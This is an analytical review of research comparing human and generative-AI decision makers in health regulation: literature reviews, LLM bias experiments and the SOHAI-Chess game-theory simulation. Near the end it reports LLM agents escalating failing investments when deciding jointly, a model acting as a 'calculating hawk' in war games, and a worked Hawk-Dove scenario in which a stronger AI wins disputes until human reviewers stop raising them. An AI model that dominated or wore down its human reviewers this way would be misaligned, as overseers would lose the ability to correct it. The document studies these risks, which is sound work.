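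Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. In a reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if the AI were more efficient. He distinguishes governing from specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Approving a cancer drug involves both. Estimating how many patients will suffer liver damage is a task in his sense, but deciding whether a few more months of life are worth that risk is part of governing.

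## Literature reviews that compare human and AI decision makers

Most arguments for keeping people in charge are about who has the right to decide, but Doreswamy and Horstmanshof focus on ability. To find out whether people have useful traits that AI lacks, they reviewed research on human decision makers, did the same for AI, and compared the results. The traits, which they call "attributes", include strengths such as expertise, weaknesses such as bias, and others, such as fear, that could help or harm.

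### The 2022 plan

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof published a protocol, a document that fixes the methods before the work begins, with four steps:

1. Review the literature for attributes that influence human decisions in health regulation and policy.
2. Do the same for AI decisions.
3. Compare the two lists, first in words and then mathematically, to see whether people have any unique attributes that improve decisions.
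4. Build a simulation in which a virtual human and a virtual AI, each with the attributes from the reviews, interact in a virtual health system.

In phase 1 (steps 1 to 3), Doreswamy and Horstmanshof asked whether people will keep meaningful decision-making roles. In phase 2 (step 4), they asked whether people will do so by competing, cooperating or converging with AI. They also wanted to know what part intuition might play in a field that rationality has long dominated.

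Researchers have plenty of guidance on writing a protocol for a single review, but Doreswamy and Horstmanshof found little for a project that combines several methods. So they wrote what they call a "protocol of protocols", one document with a separate plan for each step, and offered it as a model for others. Readers can also check the later papers against it.

For the mathematical part of step 3 they favoured qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for comparing historical cases. As the systematic review *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) to address causality* explains, QCA uses set theory to find which conditions, alone or in combination, are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Suppose a researcher looks back at four drug safety decisions and records three conditions and a result for each:

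| Expert reviewer | Committee debate | AI check | Decision held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

Both decisions that held up had an expert reviewer, so an expert is necessary in this tiny set. An expert alone isn't sufficient, because the third decision had one and still failed, but an expert together with either a debate or an AI check is sufficient. QCA can therefore find two different routes to a good decision that an average would not show.

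Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) needs cases that a researcher can code on every condition and on the outcome. *Prioritizing Equity*, a QCA study of community coalitions, puts the ideal number of cases at 10 to 50. Two lists of attributes contain no cases, because they don't record any decisions that the attributes influenced or how those decisions turned out.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof expected their data to be about the right size for QCA, and the 45 human attributes they found do fall between 10 and 50. But that range refers to the number of cases, which are the rows in a table like the one above, and attributes would be the columns. With 45 yes-or-no columns, there would be two to the power of 45 possible combinations, or about 35 trillion. The protocol's two fallbacks, cross-case analysis and linear regression, also need cases. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof published only the comparison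 in words. This was the largest departure from their plan, and it was almost unavoidable given how they had designed steps 1 and 2.

### Eight papers on human decision makers

Step 1 was published as a scoping review, which maps the existing literature on a topic. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2023), in *Attributes That Influence Human Decision-Making in Complex Health Services*, searched four systems for peer-reviewed papers in English published between 1976 and 2022. They found 167 records, or 81 after removing duplicates, and excluded 69 of these based on their titles and abstracts. They read the other 12 in full and kept four, then found four more in the references of those four.

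The eight papers yielded 45 attributes. Rationality appears in seven papers and expertise in five. Morality and phronesis appear in four each. Phronesis is a Greek term for practical wisdom, which Doreswamy and Horstmanshof define as the ability to apply personal, specialist or experiential knowledge. Cognitive bias and collective understanding appear in three papers each. Another 32 attributes, among them humility, discretion and fear, appear in only one paper each.

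Eight papers is very few for a subject that political scientists and health economists have studied for decades. The search terms probably missed a good deal, since the reference lists of four papers doubled the total. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof acknowledge that other databases might have produced more papers and that their limits on language, date and type of publication may have excluded relevant work. Although the search went back to 1976, the eight papers date from 1997 to 2020. They include a study of panels that ration care in England's NHS, a case study of nurse staffing in Ontario and an article about cognitive biases during COVID-19.

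The figure of seven out of eight for rationality includes any paper that discusses it, whether in support or criticism, so it doesn't show that health officials mostly decide rationally. Several of the papers criticise it. Greenhalgh and Russell argued in 2009 that a purely rational, evidence-based framework can't properly handle competing options when the choice depends on values. Tenbensel argued in 2000 that putting measures such as cost-utility first devalues specialist expertise and the experience of ordinary people.

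Doreswamy and Horstmanshof notice the criticism. They conclude that rationality is entrenched in how people talk about decisions, and that a "counter narrative" gives more weight to other human attributes. But a count of mentions can't distinguish between these two views. For the simulation in step 4, Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, also divided each count by eight and used the result as the strength of that trait in the virtual human, so rationality was set at 0.88 and morality at 0.50.

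### Twenty-one articles on generative AI

The protocol included plans for a second scoping review, covering AI in general with no limit on the year of publication. *Generative AI Decision-Making Attributes in Complex Health Services* (Doreswamy and Horstmanshof, 2025), published in January 2025, was narrower. It was a rapid review, a quicker kind of literature review, and covered only articles from 2023 and 2024 on generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes LLMs.

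The review cites the speed of change in the field as the reason for its rapid format, which is reasonable. But the restriction leaves out prediction software, which governments had used for years before ChatGPT. Neither Flint's pipe-finding tool nor the sepsis tool that performed worse than hospitals had hoped would count as AI in this review.

The search on 11 February 2024 produced 1,550 records, 1,176 of them from the ProQuest databases. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof read 99 articles in full and kept 21. Fourteen of the 21 came from the first 300 results on Google Scholar, whose ranking depends partly on popularity. On ProQuest they excluded many subjects, presumably to remove articles about patient care, but these included pandemics, vaccines, epidemiology, clinical trials and patient safety, which are a large part of what health regulators and policymakers deal with. Articles about ChatGPT's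 answers on COVID-19 and on vaccination myths were included only because they appeared in the Google Scholar results.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof sorted the attributes into 20 categories. The most common were learning (21 mentions), understanding (18), bias (14), pattern recognition (8) and analysis (7). They report 111 sub-categories, but their table contains only 60 different ones, with 110 mentions in total, so 111 is probably a count of mentions that is off by one.

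Many of these attributes describe how engineers build or use an AI system. The largest item under "learning", with six mentions, is deep learning, the technology behind all LLMs. The category also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. Such attributes may help explain why a system performs well, but they don't show how it makes decisions, much as a regulator's university degree doesn't show how she handles a case.

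The counts are no better a guide to importance for AI than they were for people. The table has 21 mentions of learning but only one of fabrication, which Doreswamy and Horstmanshof call hallucination. Yet they say in their introduction that it may be one of the most significant problems with generative AI, and their summaries list it for two of the 21 articles.

Judging by those summaries, none of the 21 articles studied an AI making a regulatory or policy decision. Many are general discussions of ethics, digital health or how to write good prompts. A few contain tests. In one, ChatGPT's responses to vaccination myths were about 85% accurate and easy to understand, but some were misleading, and the paid version did better than the free one. In another, ChatGPT took a professional public health exam. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof inferred "structured thinking" from its good answers on research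 methods and "inadequate or incorrect understanding" from its weaker answers on practical scenarios. Both inferences are reasonable, but the exam results are more informative about what the model could do than either label is.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof concluded that generative AI had no moral compass and couldn't take responsibility for its output, and that more work was needed before anyone applied it to health regulation and policy. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on how good the models are, but most of the rest does, and the articles describe the models of 2023. Their literature search took place before the release of models that reason at length before answering, and before agents were in ordinary use.

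### Sorting the two lists

Step 3 is the preprint *A Comparison Between Human and Generative AI Decision-Making Attributes* (Doreswamy and Horstmanshof, May 2025). It compares the 45 human attributes with the 20 AI categories and gives each human attribute one of four labels.

A "match" is an attribute that humans and AI share, and there are only two, logic and adaptability. "Related" attributes have a common basis but take different forms, such as human expertise and AI learning, or human rationality and AI analysis. In a "mirror image", one side has what the other lacks, such as human empathy or AI's large memory. All other attributes are "unique".

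They also labelled every attribute as helpful, detrimental or context-dependent. They labelled emotion context-dependent because compassion can improve a decision, while the stress and burnout that health workers suffered during COVID-19 made decisions worse. Their method section gives no rule for assigning any of these labels, and they acknowledge that the second set involves subjective judgement.

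The review uses the sorted lists to identify four areas where people have an advantage. These are ethical and moral reasoning, dealing with other people, understanding context, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). AI's strengths are information retrieval, pattern recognition and memory. Because each side is strong where the other is weak, the review concludes that cooperation is more likely than pure competition. It suggests that people who want to keep meaningful roles should develop their uniquely human attributes and learn enough about the technology to work with AI.

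### A recount of the table

The comparison's table has a row for each human attribute, so anyone can check the totals. They don't agree with the text:

| | Total in the text | Total from the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes unique to humans | 25 | 31 |
| Human attributes: helpful / detrimental / context-dependent | 26 / 2 / 17 | 33 / 2 / 10 |
| Human attributes both unique and helpful | 17 | 21 |
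| AI categories: helpful / detrimental / context-dependent | 14 / 3 / 3 | 13 / 5 / 2 |

The text is also slightly inconsistent. It lists 17 unique attributes that are helpful and nine that depend on context, which makes 26 rather than 25. Its list omits four helpful attributes that appear in the table: give and take, critical reflection, social considerations and political considerations. Yet Doreswamy and Horstmanshof count the last three among people's advantages later in the text. For AI, the table's rows match the totals in their own rapid review, so that mistake is almost certainly in the text.

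The recount reverses one result. In the text, 70% of AI's attributes are helpful, compared with 58% of people's, but in the rows the shares are 65% for AI and 73% for people.

Neither version of the percentages means much, because the two lists divide attributes at different levels of detail. The AI list puts 12 kinds of learning into one category, while the human list counts rationality, logic, narrative reasoning and dialogical reasoning separately. Grouping the human attributes as broadly as the AI ones would change the percentages again. The errors also don't change the main conclusion, since people have a long list of attributes that AI supposedly lacks in both versions, and the correct count, if anything, makes that list longer.

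The list is long, but 26 of the 31 attributes that the table marks as unique to humans appear in only one of the eight papers. Even the familiar contrast between human empathy and AI's lack of it rests on one paper about people and one article about AI.

### Traits that nobody mentioned

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof counted an attribute as unique to humans if it was in the human list and they saw nothing corresponding to it in the AI list. Applied in reverse, the same rule makes three attributes unique to generative AI: hallucinations, ambiguity and attention. But people also pay attention, and many ministerial statements are ambiguous. These traits are missing from the human list because it came from eight papers about health policy, where there was no reason to mention them. The absence of humility or aspiration from 21 articles about ChatGPT is equally weak evidence that AI lacks them.

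The papers on human decision-making mostly contrasted one human way of deciding with another, such as calculation with experience. Because they didn't compare people with machines, they could not have shown that anything was unique to people. Many of the AI articles did compare ChatGPT with people, and noted what it lacked. This may be why the AI list includes "lack of empathy" and "lack of privacy", while the human list has hardly any such gaps apart from limited memory.

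Some of the differences in the table are only differences in wording. The table lists "deliberation" and "thoughtfulness" as unique to humans, but it lists "reasoning", "step by step reasoning" and "structured thinking" under AI. It also lists "ability to deal with complexity" as unique to humans, though one of AI's sub-categories is "analysis of complexity". Pairing these terms would remove three items from the list of unique human traits without any new evidence about people or AI.

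Contextual understanding is the most awkward example. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof make it one of the four areas of human advantage, yet it was also the AI sub-category that appeared most often in their rapid review, with ten mentions. They suspect that AI understands context less deeply than humans do and misses cultural and political subtleties, and two of the 21 articles describe its understanding as superficial or inadequate. That may well have been true of the models in question, but it is a claim about how well AI understands context, which can't be tested with a table of the traits each side has.

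Lists of this kind go out of date as machines improve. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up 11 statements about what people and machines each do better, for a report on air traffic control. They noted that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, from examples to a general rule, which is roughly what machine learning now does. They also warned that they couldn't foresee what future machines would do. *Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) described people as flexible, creative and adaptable, and machines as good at repetitive tasks, complex patterns and large amounts of data. Less than four years later, Doreswamy and Horstmanshof included both creativity and adaptability in their list of AI attributes.

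### Testing a trait: sunk costs

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof make the testable claim that AI isn't prone to escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. A health ministry, for example, might go on paying for a useless screening programme because it has already spent millions on it. They say that AI has no emotional attachment to its earlier decisions, and that researchers have so far seen the closely related sunk cost fallacy only in humans.

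For the second claim, they cite "The sunk cost effect in pigeons and humans". *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that several experiments have demonstrated the sunk cost fallacy in animals. In one set-up, a pigeon facing a long series of pecks for food could peck a different key at any time to start a new trial, which might be much shorter.

The claim about AI held up in some conditions and failed badly in others. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The model played a financial executive who puts $10 million into one of two company divisions, learns how that division has done, and then divides another $20 million between the two. People in the original experiment were most likely to put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model did the opposite, giving a failing division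 it had chosen only $4.65 million on average. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to reinvest after bad results.

Barkett and colleagues then had two AI agents discuss the decision in three rounds of messages. The agents escalated in 46.2% of trials when one decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals who had to decide jointly.

In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, owned stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt gave the character selfish reasons to favour the division, and the model may have been playing the part. The experiment with two equals is more worrying for a health agency, because an obvious way to check an AI's draft assessment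 would be to have it discuss the draft with another AI.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk cost effect in a different model, gpt-oss-120B. But other human-like biases appeared or disappeared depending on how the task was worded. In one test, several scripted participants gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines before the model answered. The model never conformed when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the famous psychology experiment that the test was copying. Naming the experiment hardly affected two Llama models from Meta.

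Bose also tested anchoring, the tendency to lean towards a number one has just seen. The number had no effect on the same gpt-oss model's answers when the model could already supply the true figure, but it almost completely determined them when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that relying on the number in the second case could be rational, because it was the only information available.

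Whether AI shares a human weakness therefore depends on the model, its role and sometimes a few words in the prompt. Human weaknesses probably vary with the situation too, since people behave differently alone and in committees. A table with one entry per attribute for humans and one for AI can't show this variation.

### Compete, cooperate or converge

The protocol named three possible futures, competition, cooperation and convergence, and the comparison gives these labels some content. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof use "competition" to mean that one side has a clear advantage and gains little from the other. Their example is policy work that involves a lot of repetition or searching for patterns in large data sets, for which people may lack the stamina. Cooperation suits work that needs different ways of thinking. In planning a policy, people might contribute ethical judgement and a sense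 of context while AI works through the data. Convergence is the vaguest label. It means that people and AI might grow more alike, or even merge into a new entity. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof say it is unclear whether this will happen or what form it would take, and their comparison can't show whether people and AI are becoming more alike because it covers only one point in time.

Their preference for cooperation rests on the claim that people and AI have complementary strengths. But by their own count, 17 of the 20 AI categories overlap with human attributes. If people and AI can do many of the same things, an employer may not need both.

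It is better not to treat mentions as a measure of importance, as the simulation does, and in that case they support neither prediction. The 14 human attributes that have some counterpart in AI have 34 mentions, or about 2.4 each, while the 31 unique ones have 38, or about 1.2 each. Rationality, expertise and phronesis are all in the first group. If mentions did measure importance, AI would have a version of most of what matters most in health policy decisions, which would point towards competition.

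Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone. Even real differences between the two don't guarantee this, because one has to recognise and correct the other's mistakes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 licence applications that each have a right answer, an AI alone would get 90 right and a reviewer alone would get 80. Both are right on 74, only the AI is right on 16, only the reviewer is right on six, and both are wrong on four. When they agree, their answer stands, and when they disagree, the reviewer decides. The pair does better than the AI alone only if she overrules it correctly more often than wrongly. If she correctly overrules it in four of the six cases where only she was right, and wrongly overrules it in three of the 16 where only it was right,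 the pair gets 91 right. If she wrongly overrules it in five of the 16 instead, the pair gets 89 right, one fewer than the AI alone.

This result partly supports Doreswamy and Horstmanshof, because people and AI can only correct each other if they make different mistakes, and different strengths may well lead to different mistakes. But the benefit depends on how often the reviewer can tell which of them is wrong, which a list of attributes doesn't show. Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap" in an analysis of seven clinical case studies. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, the person may correct it less, and the pair loses the benefit of what the person knows. Their framework needs a right answer to compare decisions with, so it fits licence renewals and parts of a drug assessment much better than it fits a decision to close schools.

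Dividing work by strengths also assumes that those strengths don't change when the work is reassigned. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies an old criticism of Fitts's list to present-day AI. The criticism concerns the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the system. At a drug agency, for example, the expertise and practical wisdom that the human papers often mention may depend on doing the searching and drafting that AI would take over.

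"Cooperation", like "human in the loop", does not specify who is in charge. If an AI decides which factories may stay open while staff call them for missing paperwork, people and AI are cooperating, and each is doing what it does well, but nobody on the staff has a meaningful decision-making role. A prediction of cooperation is therefore compatible with either answer to the programme's question.

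### From a useful trait to a job

Even if all 31 attributes were unique to people and 21 of them improved decisions, people could still lose their decision-making roles, because in QCA terms a useful trait is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a role. British ministers took power over NICE's cost threshold as elected politicians, without having to show that they were wise or compassionate. An agency that has to cut its budget may dismiss reviewers who have both qualities. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof say only that unique attributes may help people stay in these roles.

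A few of the attributes are relevant to the argument from accountability instead. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof classify fear and monetary motivation as uniquely human and context-dependent, since they can distort a decision. But an official who fears for her job or salary also has a reason to be careful. That benefit comes from how institutions hold people to account, which a comparison of abilities leaves out.

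The advice to develop uniquely human attributes is risky if the list of those attributes is wrong. An agency might train its reviewers in empathy and building relationships, assuming that AI will handle the analysis, and end up with staff who can't tell when the analysis is mistaken. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also recommend technical literacy. A reviewer who has to overrule an AI on the statistics of a cancer trial may need that more than anything on the list, even though AI is good at statistics too.

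Doreswamy and Horstmanshof acknowledge several of these limits. They relied on literature reviews and didn't observe any decisions, and they say this approach could miss new attributes in AI systems that are changing fast. They also didn't measure how important each attribute is or how it affects the quality of decisions. They propose studying people and AI working together in real settings, measuring decision quality under competition, cooperation and convergence, and following both people and AI over time. A health agency could start by recording in its own files, for each decision, who or what did the analysis, whether a person changed the result, and whether the decision held up. With a few dozen such cases, Doreswamy and Horstmanshof could carry out the mathematical comparison they planned in 2022.

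## A simulation of humans and AI in health policy

The last step of the 2022 plan was a simulation, which did not need real cases. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof published it in August 2026. Their software, SOHAI-Chess (Simulation of Human-AI Interaction in Complex Health Services), is an agent-based model, a program in which simplified decision makers follow rules and interact over many rounds. One agent represents a person who works in health policy or regulation, and the other represents an LLM, which can be ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

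The two agents play three games from evolutionary game theory rather than assessing drugs or dividing a budget. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the theory in 1973 to explain why animals rarely fight to the death. In it, strategies that earn more become more common, so players don't have to work out their best move, as ordinary game theory usually assumes they do. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rival strategy can spread.

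Doreswamy and Horstmanshof considered 13 models and chose three, which they link to cooperation, competition and standoffs between people and AI. Their paper doesn't give the payoffs the software uses, but textbook values are enough to show how each game works.

### Hawk-Dove

Two animals meet at a piece of food worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats if the other animal fights. Two doves share the food. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. If V is 4 and C is 10, two hawks get (4 − 10)/2, or −3 each on average.

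| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 2 |

Hawks spread among doves because a hawk earns 4 against a dove, while another dove would earn 2. Doves also spread among hawks, since a dove earns 0 against a hawk and another hawk would earn −3. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 7p on average and a dove earns 2 − 2p. These are equal when p = V/C = 0.4. Doves do better when more than 40% of the population are hawks, and hawks do better when fewer are, so the population returns to 40% hawks. Biologists call this a mixed equilibrium. It exists only if the harm from injury exceeds the value of the food.

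*Rapid environmental change in games* points out that costlier fights can leave everyone better off. If the cost of a fight, C, rises to 20, the share of hawks falls to 20% and average earnings rise from 1.2 to 1.6.

### The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

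Repetition can change this. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that this kind of reciprocity can start in an uncooperative population and resist invasion once established.

Whether it resists depends on w, the chance of another round. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone could always cooperate, always defect, or defect and cooperate in turn. Their expected total earnings are 3/(1 − w), 5 + w/(1 − w) and 5/(1 − w²):

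| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 9/10 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Always defecting stops scoring higher once w, the chance of another round, reaches 1/2, but alternating scores higher until 3(1 + w) reaches 5, at w = 2/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore stable if w is at least 2/3, which means the game lasts three rounds or more on average.

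### The War of Attrition

In this game, two players compete by waiting. Each loses 1 per unit of time until one of them quits, and the other takes a prize worth V. A fixed quitting time fails as a strategy, because if everyone else plans to quit after three hours, a player who waits a minute longer always wins.

The stable strategy is to quit at a random time that averages V. If V is 4, a player has a steady one-in-four chance of quitting per unit of time. By waiting, the opponent then gains an average of 1 per unit of time, a quarter of the prize, and loses 1, so no quitting time is better than any other. The average contest lasts 2 units, because either player may end it. Each player loses 2 on average by waiting and wins the prize of 4 half the time, so on average neither gains anything.

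### Where the traits come from

The human agent has 14 traits taken from the scoping review of human decision-making. Each trait's value is the share of the review's eight papers that mention it. The traits include rationality (0.88), expertise (0.63), morality (0.50), cognitive bias (0.38) and compassion (0.25). These values don't measure how real officials behave. Adding a ninth paper that did not mention rationality would have lowered the agent's rationality to 0.78.

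Thirteen of the traits are the ones the papers mention most. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof added the fourteenth, adaptation, because the brain changes with experience, and they call it a key trait in dealing with AI. But only one paper mentions it, so it gets the lowest value, 0.13.

The paper also doesn't explain how most of these numbers affect play, such as whether compassion of 0.25 makes the human agent more or less likely to fight in Hawk-Dove. It does describe the effect of adaptation, a learning curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the human agent also uses six standard strategies from game theory that have nothing to do with health officials, including tit-for-tat, always defecting and choosing at random.

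The AI agent has six traits:

| Trait | Source of the default value |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | Experiments in which LLMs played economic games |
| Memory depth | Two of the same experiments |
| Cost tolerance | Two studies of LLMs in game theory |
| Learning and autonomy | Assumptions based on published training methods |
| Capability | Two general benchmarks, HELM and MMLU |

The papers behind the last two rows date from 2020 to 2023, so they describe much weaker models than those that agencies can use now. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof planned in 2022 to use values from their review of AI decision-making, but none of the values comes from it. SOHAI-Chess also lacks the planned virtual health system. It has no patients, drug applications, deadlines or laws. The main part of it that comes from health policy is the values of the human traits, and Doreswamy and Horstmanshof say that changing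 the traits would adapt the system to defence or education.

### The results

With the default settings, Claude and the human agent tend towards "cooperative co-evolution" in Hawk-Dove, "cooperative reciprocity" in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a "resource-sharing convention" in the War of Attrition. Claude's combined result is also cooperative. SOHAI-Chess also produces results for ChatGPT and Gemini, on a colour scale from competitive through mixed to cooperative. The question in the 2022 plan was whether people would compete, cooperate or converge with AI, but this scale does not include convergence.

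In their discussion, Doreswamy and Horstmanshof write that the simulation points to a mixed equilibrium in which neither cooperation nor competition dominates, which seems to contradict the Hawk-Dove result. The two statements are compatible if "cooperative" means a mixture with few hawks. If C were 40 in the textbook game, only 10% of players would be hawks. But the expectation of a mixed equilibrium can't have come from the simulation, because they had already stated it in almost the same words in their May 2025 preprint, which contained no simulation.

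Doreswamy and Horstmanshof say that outcomes emerge from many rounds of play and aren't fixed in advance. This is true of the War of Attrition, for which the software runs thousands of random contests, but the software calculates the Hawk-Dove result directly from a formula. They list reproducibility as a strength, and anyone who runs SOHAI-Chess with the same settings should get the same answer. That makes the work easier to check, but it doesn't show that the model's assumptions are right.

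According to the July 2026 version of the preprint, Claude also helped write the code, which Doreswamy tested and finalised. There is no sign that Claude's involvement favoured Claude, but an independent check of the code would be worthwhile.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof acknowledge that they examined only three models, assumed that AI capabilities will grow predictably, and paid limited attention to culture and ethics. They call for studies of real interactions between people and AI. They also say their approach is valuable less for any one prediction than for the range of settings where others could use it. The evidence supports this modest claim better than it supports a forecast of cooperation.

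### Cooperation in, cooperation out

Claude starts with a relatively high value for cooperation and a moderate one for autonomy, which Doreswamy and Horstmanshof say reflect its design as a collaborative tool. The games produce cooperation, a result they note is consistent with the present use of LLMs to support decisions. But they had built that role into the simulation at the start, so the agreement doesn't confirm anything.

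Users can change every trait with a slider, so it would be easy to test how far each must move before the simulation stops producing cooperation. The paper describes the effect of changing only capability. If cooperation persisted despite large changes in all the other traits, the finding would be much more convincing.

A single value for cooperation is also a crude summary of how LLMs play. One of the studies behind Claude's values in the simulation is *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 generally played well in the study's Prisoner's Dilemma games, but it never cooperated again after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated in every later round. An AI can be willing to cooperate and also completely unforgiving, and these two traits would have very different effects on a long working relationship.

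The instructions matter even more. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated every time unless the other player had just exploited it. It kept to this strategy even when the prompt gave each round a 50% chance of being the last, which should make cooperation harder to sustain. But adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost all the time. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally.

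Whoever writes the AI's instructions at a health agency could therefore greatly change how much it cooperates, probably without thinking of the situation as a game. An instruction to clear as many files as possible, for example, might affect its cooperation. A simulation that treats cooperation as a property of Claude leaves out this person's influence.

The choice of game matters too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds LLMs surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma but much worse at coordination games, in which players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. GPT-4 could predict that the other player would alternate between the two options but didn't act on the prediction. A reviewer and an AI that have to agree on one recommendation are arguably in a coordination game, which SOHAI-Chess doesn't include.

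Claude appeared less cooperative in a more hostile setting. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) describes it as a "calculating hawk" in simulated international crises. Semafor warns against applying the findings to the real world because the scenarios were so extreme. The findings don't show how Claude would review a drug, but they are another reason not to give it a single fixed value for cooperation.

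### A stronger AI, or two populations

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof assume that a more capable AI makes conflict more costly, so raising Claude's capability in SOHAI-Chess leads to more restraint. In the textbook game, this amounts to raising C from 10 to 20, which halves the share of hawks.

But a more capable opponent is also more likely to win. In the version of Hawk-Dove in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, an animal's chance of winning a fight rises with its advantage in fighting ability. If V is still 4 and C is still 10, but the AI wins 80% of fights, it earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2, from fighting a hawk, more than the 0 it would get by retreating. Against a dove, it earns 4 by fighting and 2 by sharing, so it always fights. The person would lose 7.2 on average by fighting back, and so always yields. The same happens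 whenever the AI wins more than 10/14 of fights, or about 71%.

At a drug agency, for example, a reviewer might dispute an AI's recommendation. A manager would decide who is right, and the side that is overruled would lose time and credibility. If the AI wins four disputes out of five, the reviewer may stop raising them, including the one in five she would have won. Anyone counting disputes would then find none and conclude that people and AI are working together well.

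A mixed equilibrium is doubtful even when both sides are equally strong. The 40% result assumes a single population, but in this game people and AI are two populations, and each side only meets the other. Suppose 40% of each are hawks, and the AI's share drifts up to 50%. People now earn 0.5 as hawks and 1 as doves, so their share of hawks falls, say to 30%. The AI then earns 1.9 as a hawk and 1.4 as a dove, so its share rises further. This continues until the AI always takes the food and people always yield. If the AI's share had drifted down instead, people would have ended up always taking the food.

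*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* lists both of these one-sided outcomes as equilibria of Hawk-Dove, along with the mixed one. With two populations, only the one-sided outcomes are stable. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof expect neither "complete technological dominance nor rejection", but the game they chose can lead to something close to either.

The War of Attrition has a similar problem. Software loses almost nothing by waiting, while a reviewer has a deadline and other files. One stable outcome of such an unequal contest is that the reviewer gives in immediately. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof mention that outcomes could be unequal, but the result for Claude is a convention for sharing resources.

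Small changes to the simulation's assumptions, all at least as plausible as the originals, can change the outcome from cooperation to human surrender. This does not show that AI will dominate health agencies.

### Moves that the players can't make

The human agent in SOHAI-Chess can't lose its decision-making role, so the simulation can't show whether people will keep theirs. Both players keep their starting powers until the end. The human agent can't hand a file to the AI or take one back, no manager can abolish its post, and no court or legislature can overrule either player. British ministers gained power over NICE's cost threshold by changing the regulations, but none of the three games allows a comparable change.

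The scores don't measure authority either. An official who approves every AI recommendation unread might get the same cooperation score as one who checks each carefully.

The AI's payoff is also unclear. An animal in Hawk-Dove gains food and risks injury, but an LLM that drafts a drug assessment gains nothing if the official accepts the draft. Its supplier, however, wants to renew the contract, the agency's head wants shorter queues, and the drug company wants an approval. The paper's nearest example from health is how people shared resources during COVID-19, and none of the players in that example was an AI.

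The evolutionary model is also an awkward fit for AI. In these games, strategies spread because they earn more against the other player. A new version of Claude, however, replaces an old one because Anthropic releases it, whether or not the old one did well in its dealings with health officials.

The Prisoner's Dilemma might fit rival regulators better. Suppose two drug agencies compete for companies' applications by cutting human review. An agency that cuts it alone gains applications, but if both cut it, neither has an advantage and both do worse reviews. The condition on w would then mean that an agreement to keep human review is easier to sustain if the agencies expect to keep dealing with each other. A simulation of competing regulators could build on earlier work, cited by Doreswamy and Horstmanshof, that used evolutionary games to study when regulating a race to develop AI would benefit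 society.

### A simulation with trust in it

A simpler model of physicians comes closer to measuring who decides. In *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, Hofmann (2026) gave simulated physicians three traits. Competence is the chance that a physician's first answer is right, certainty is the chance that she doesn't reverse it out of self-doubt, and trust is the chance that she adopts the AI's answer when it differs from hers. Each trait could be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, which makes 27 types of physician. Each type made 10,000 decisions alone and 10,000 with each of several AIs, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

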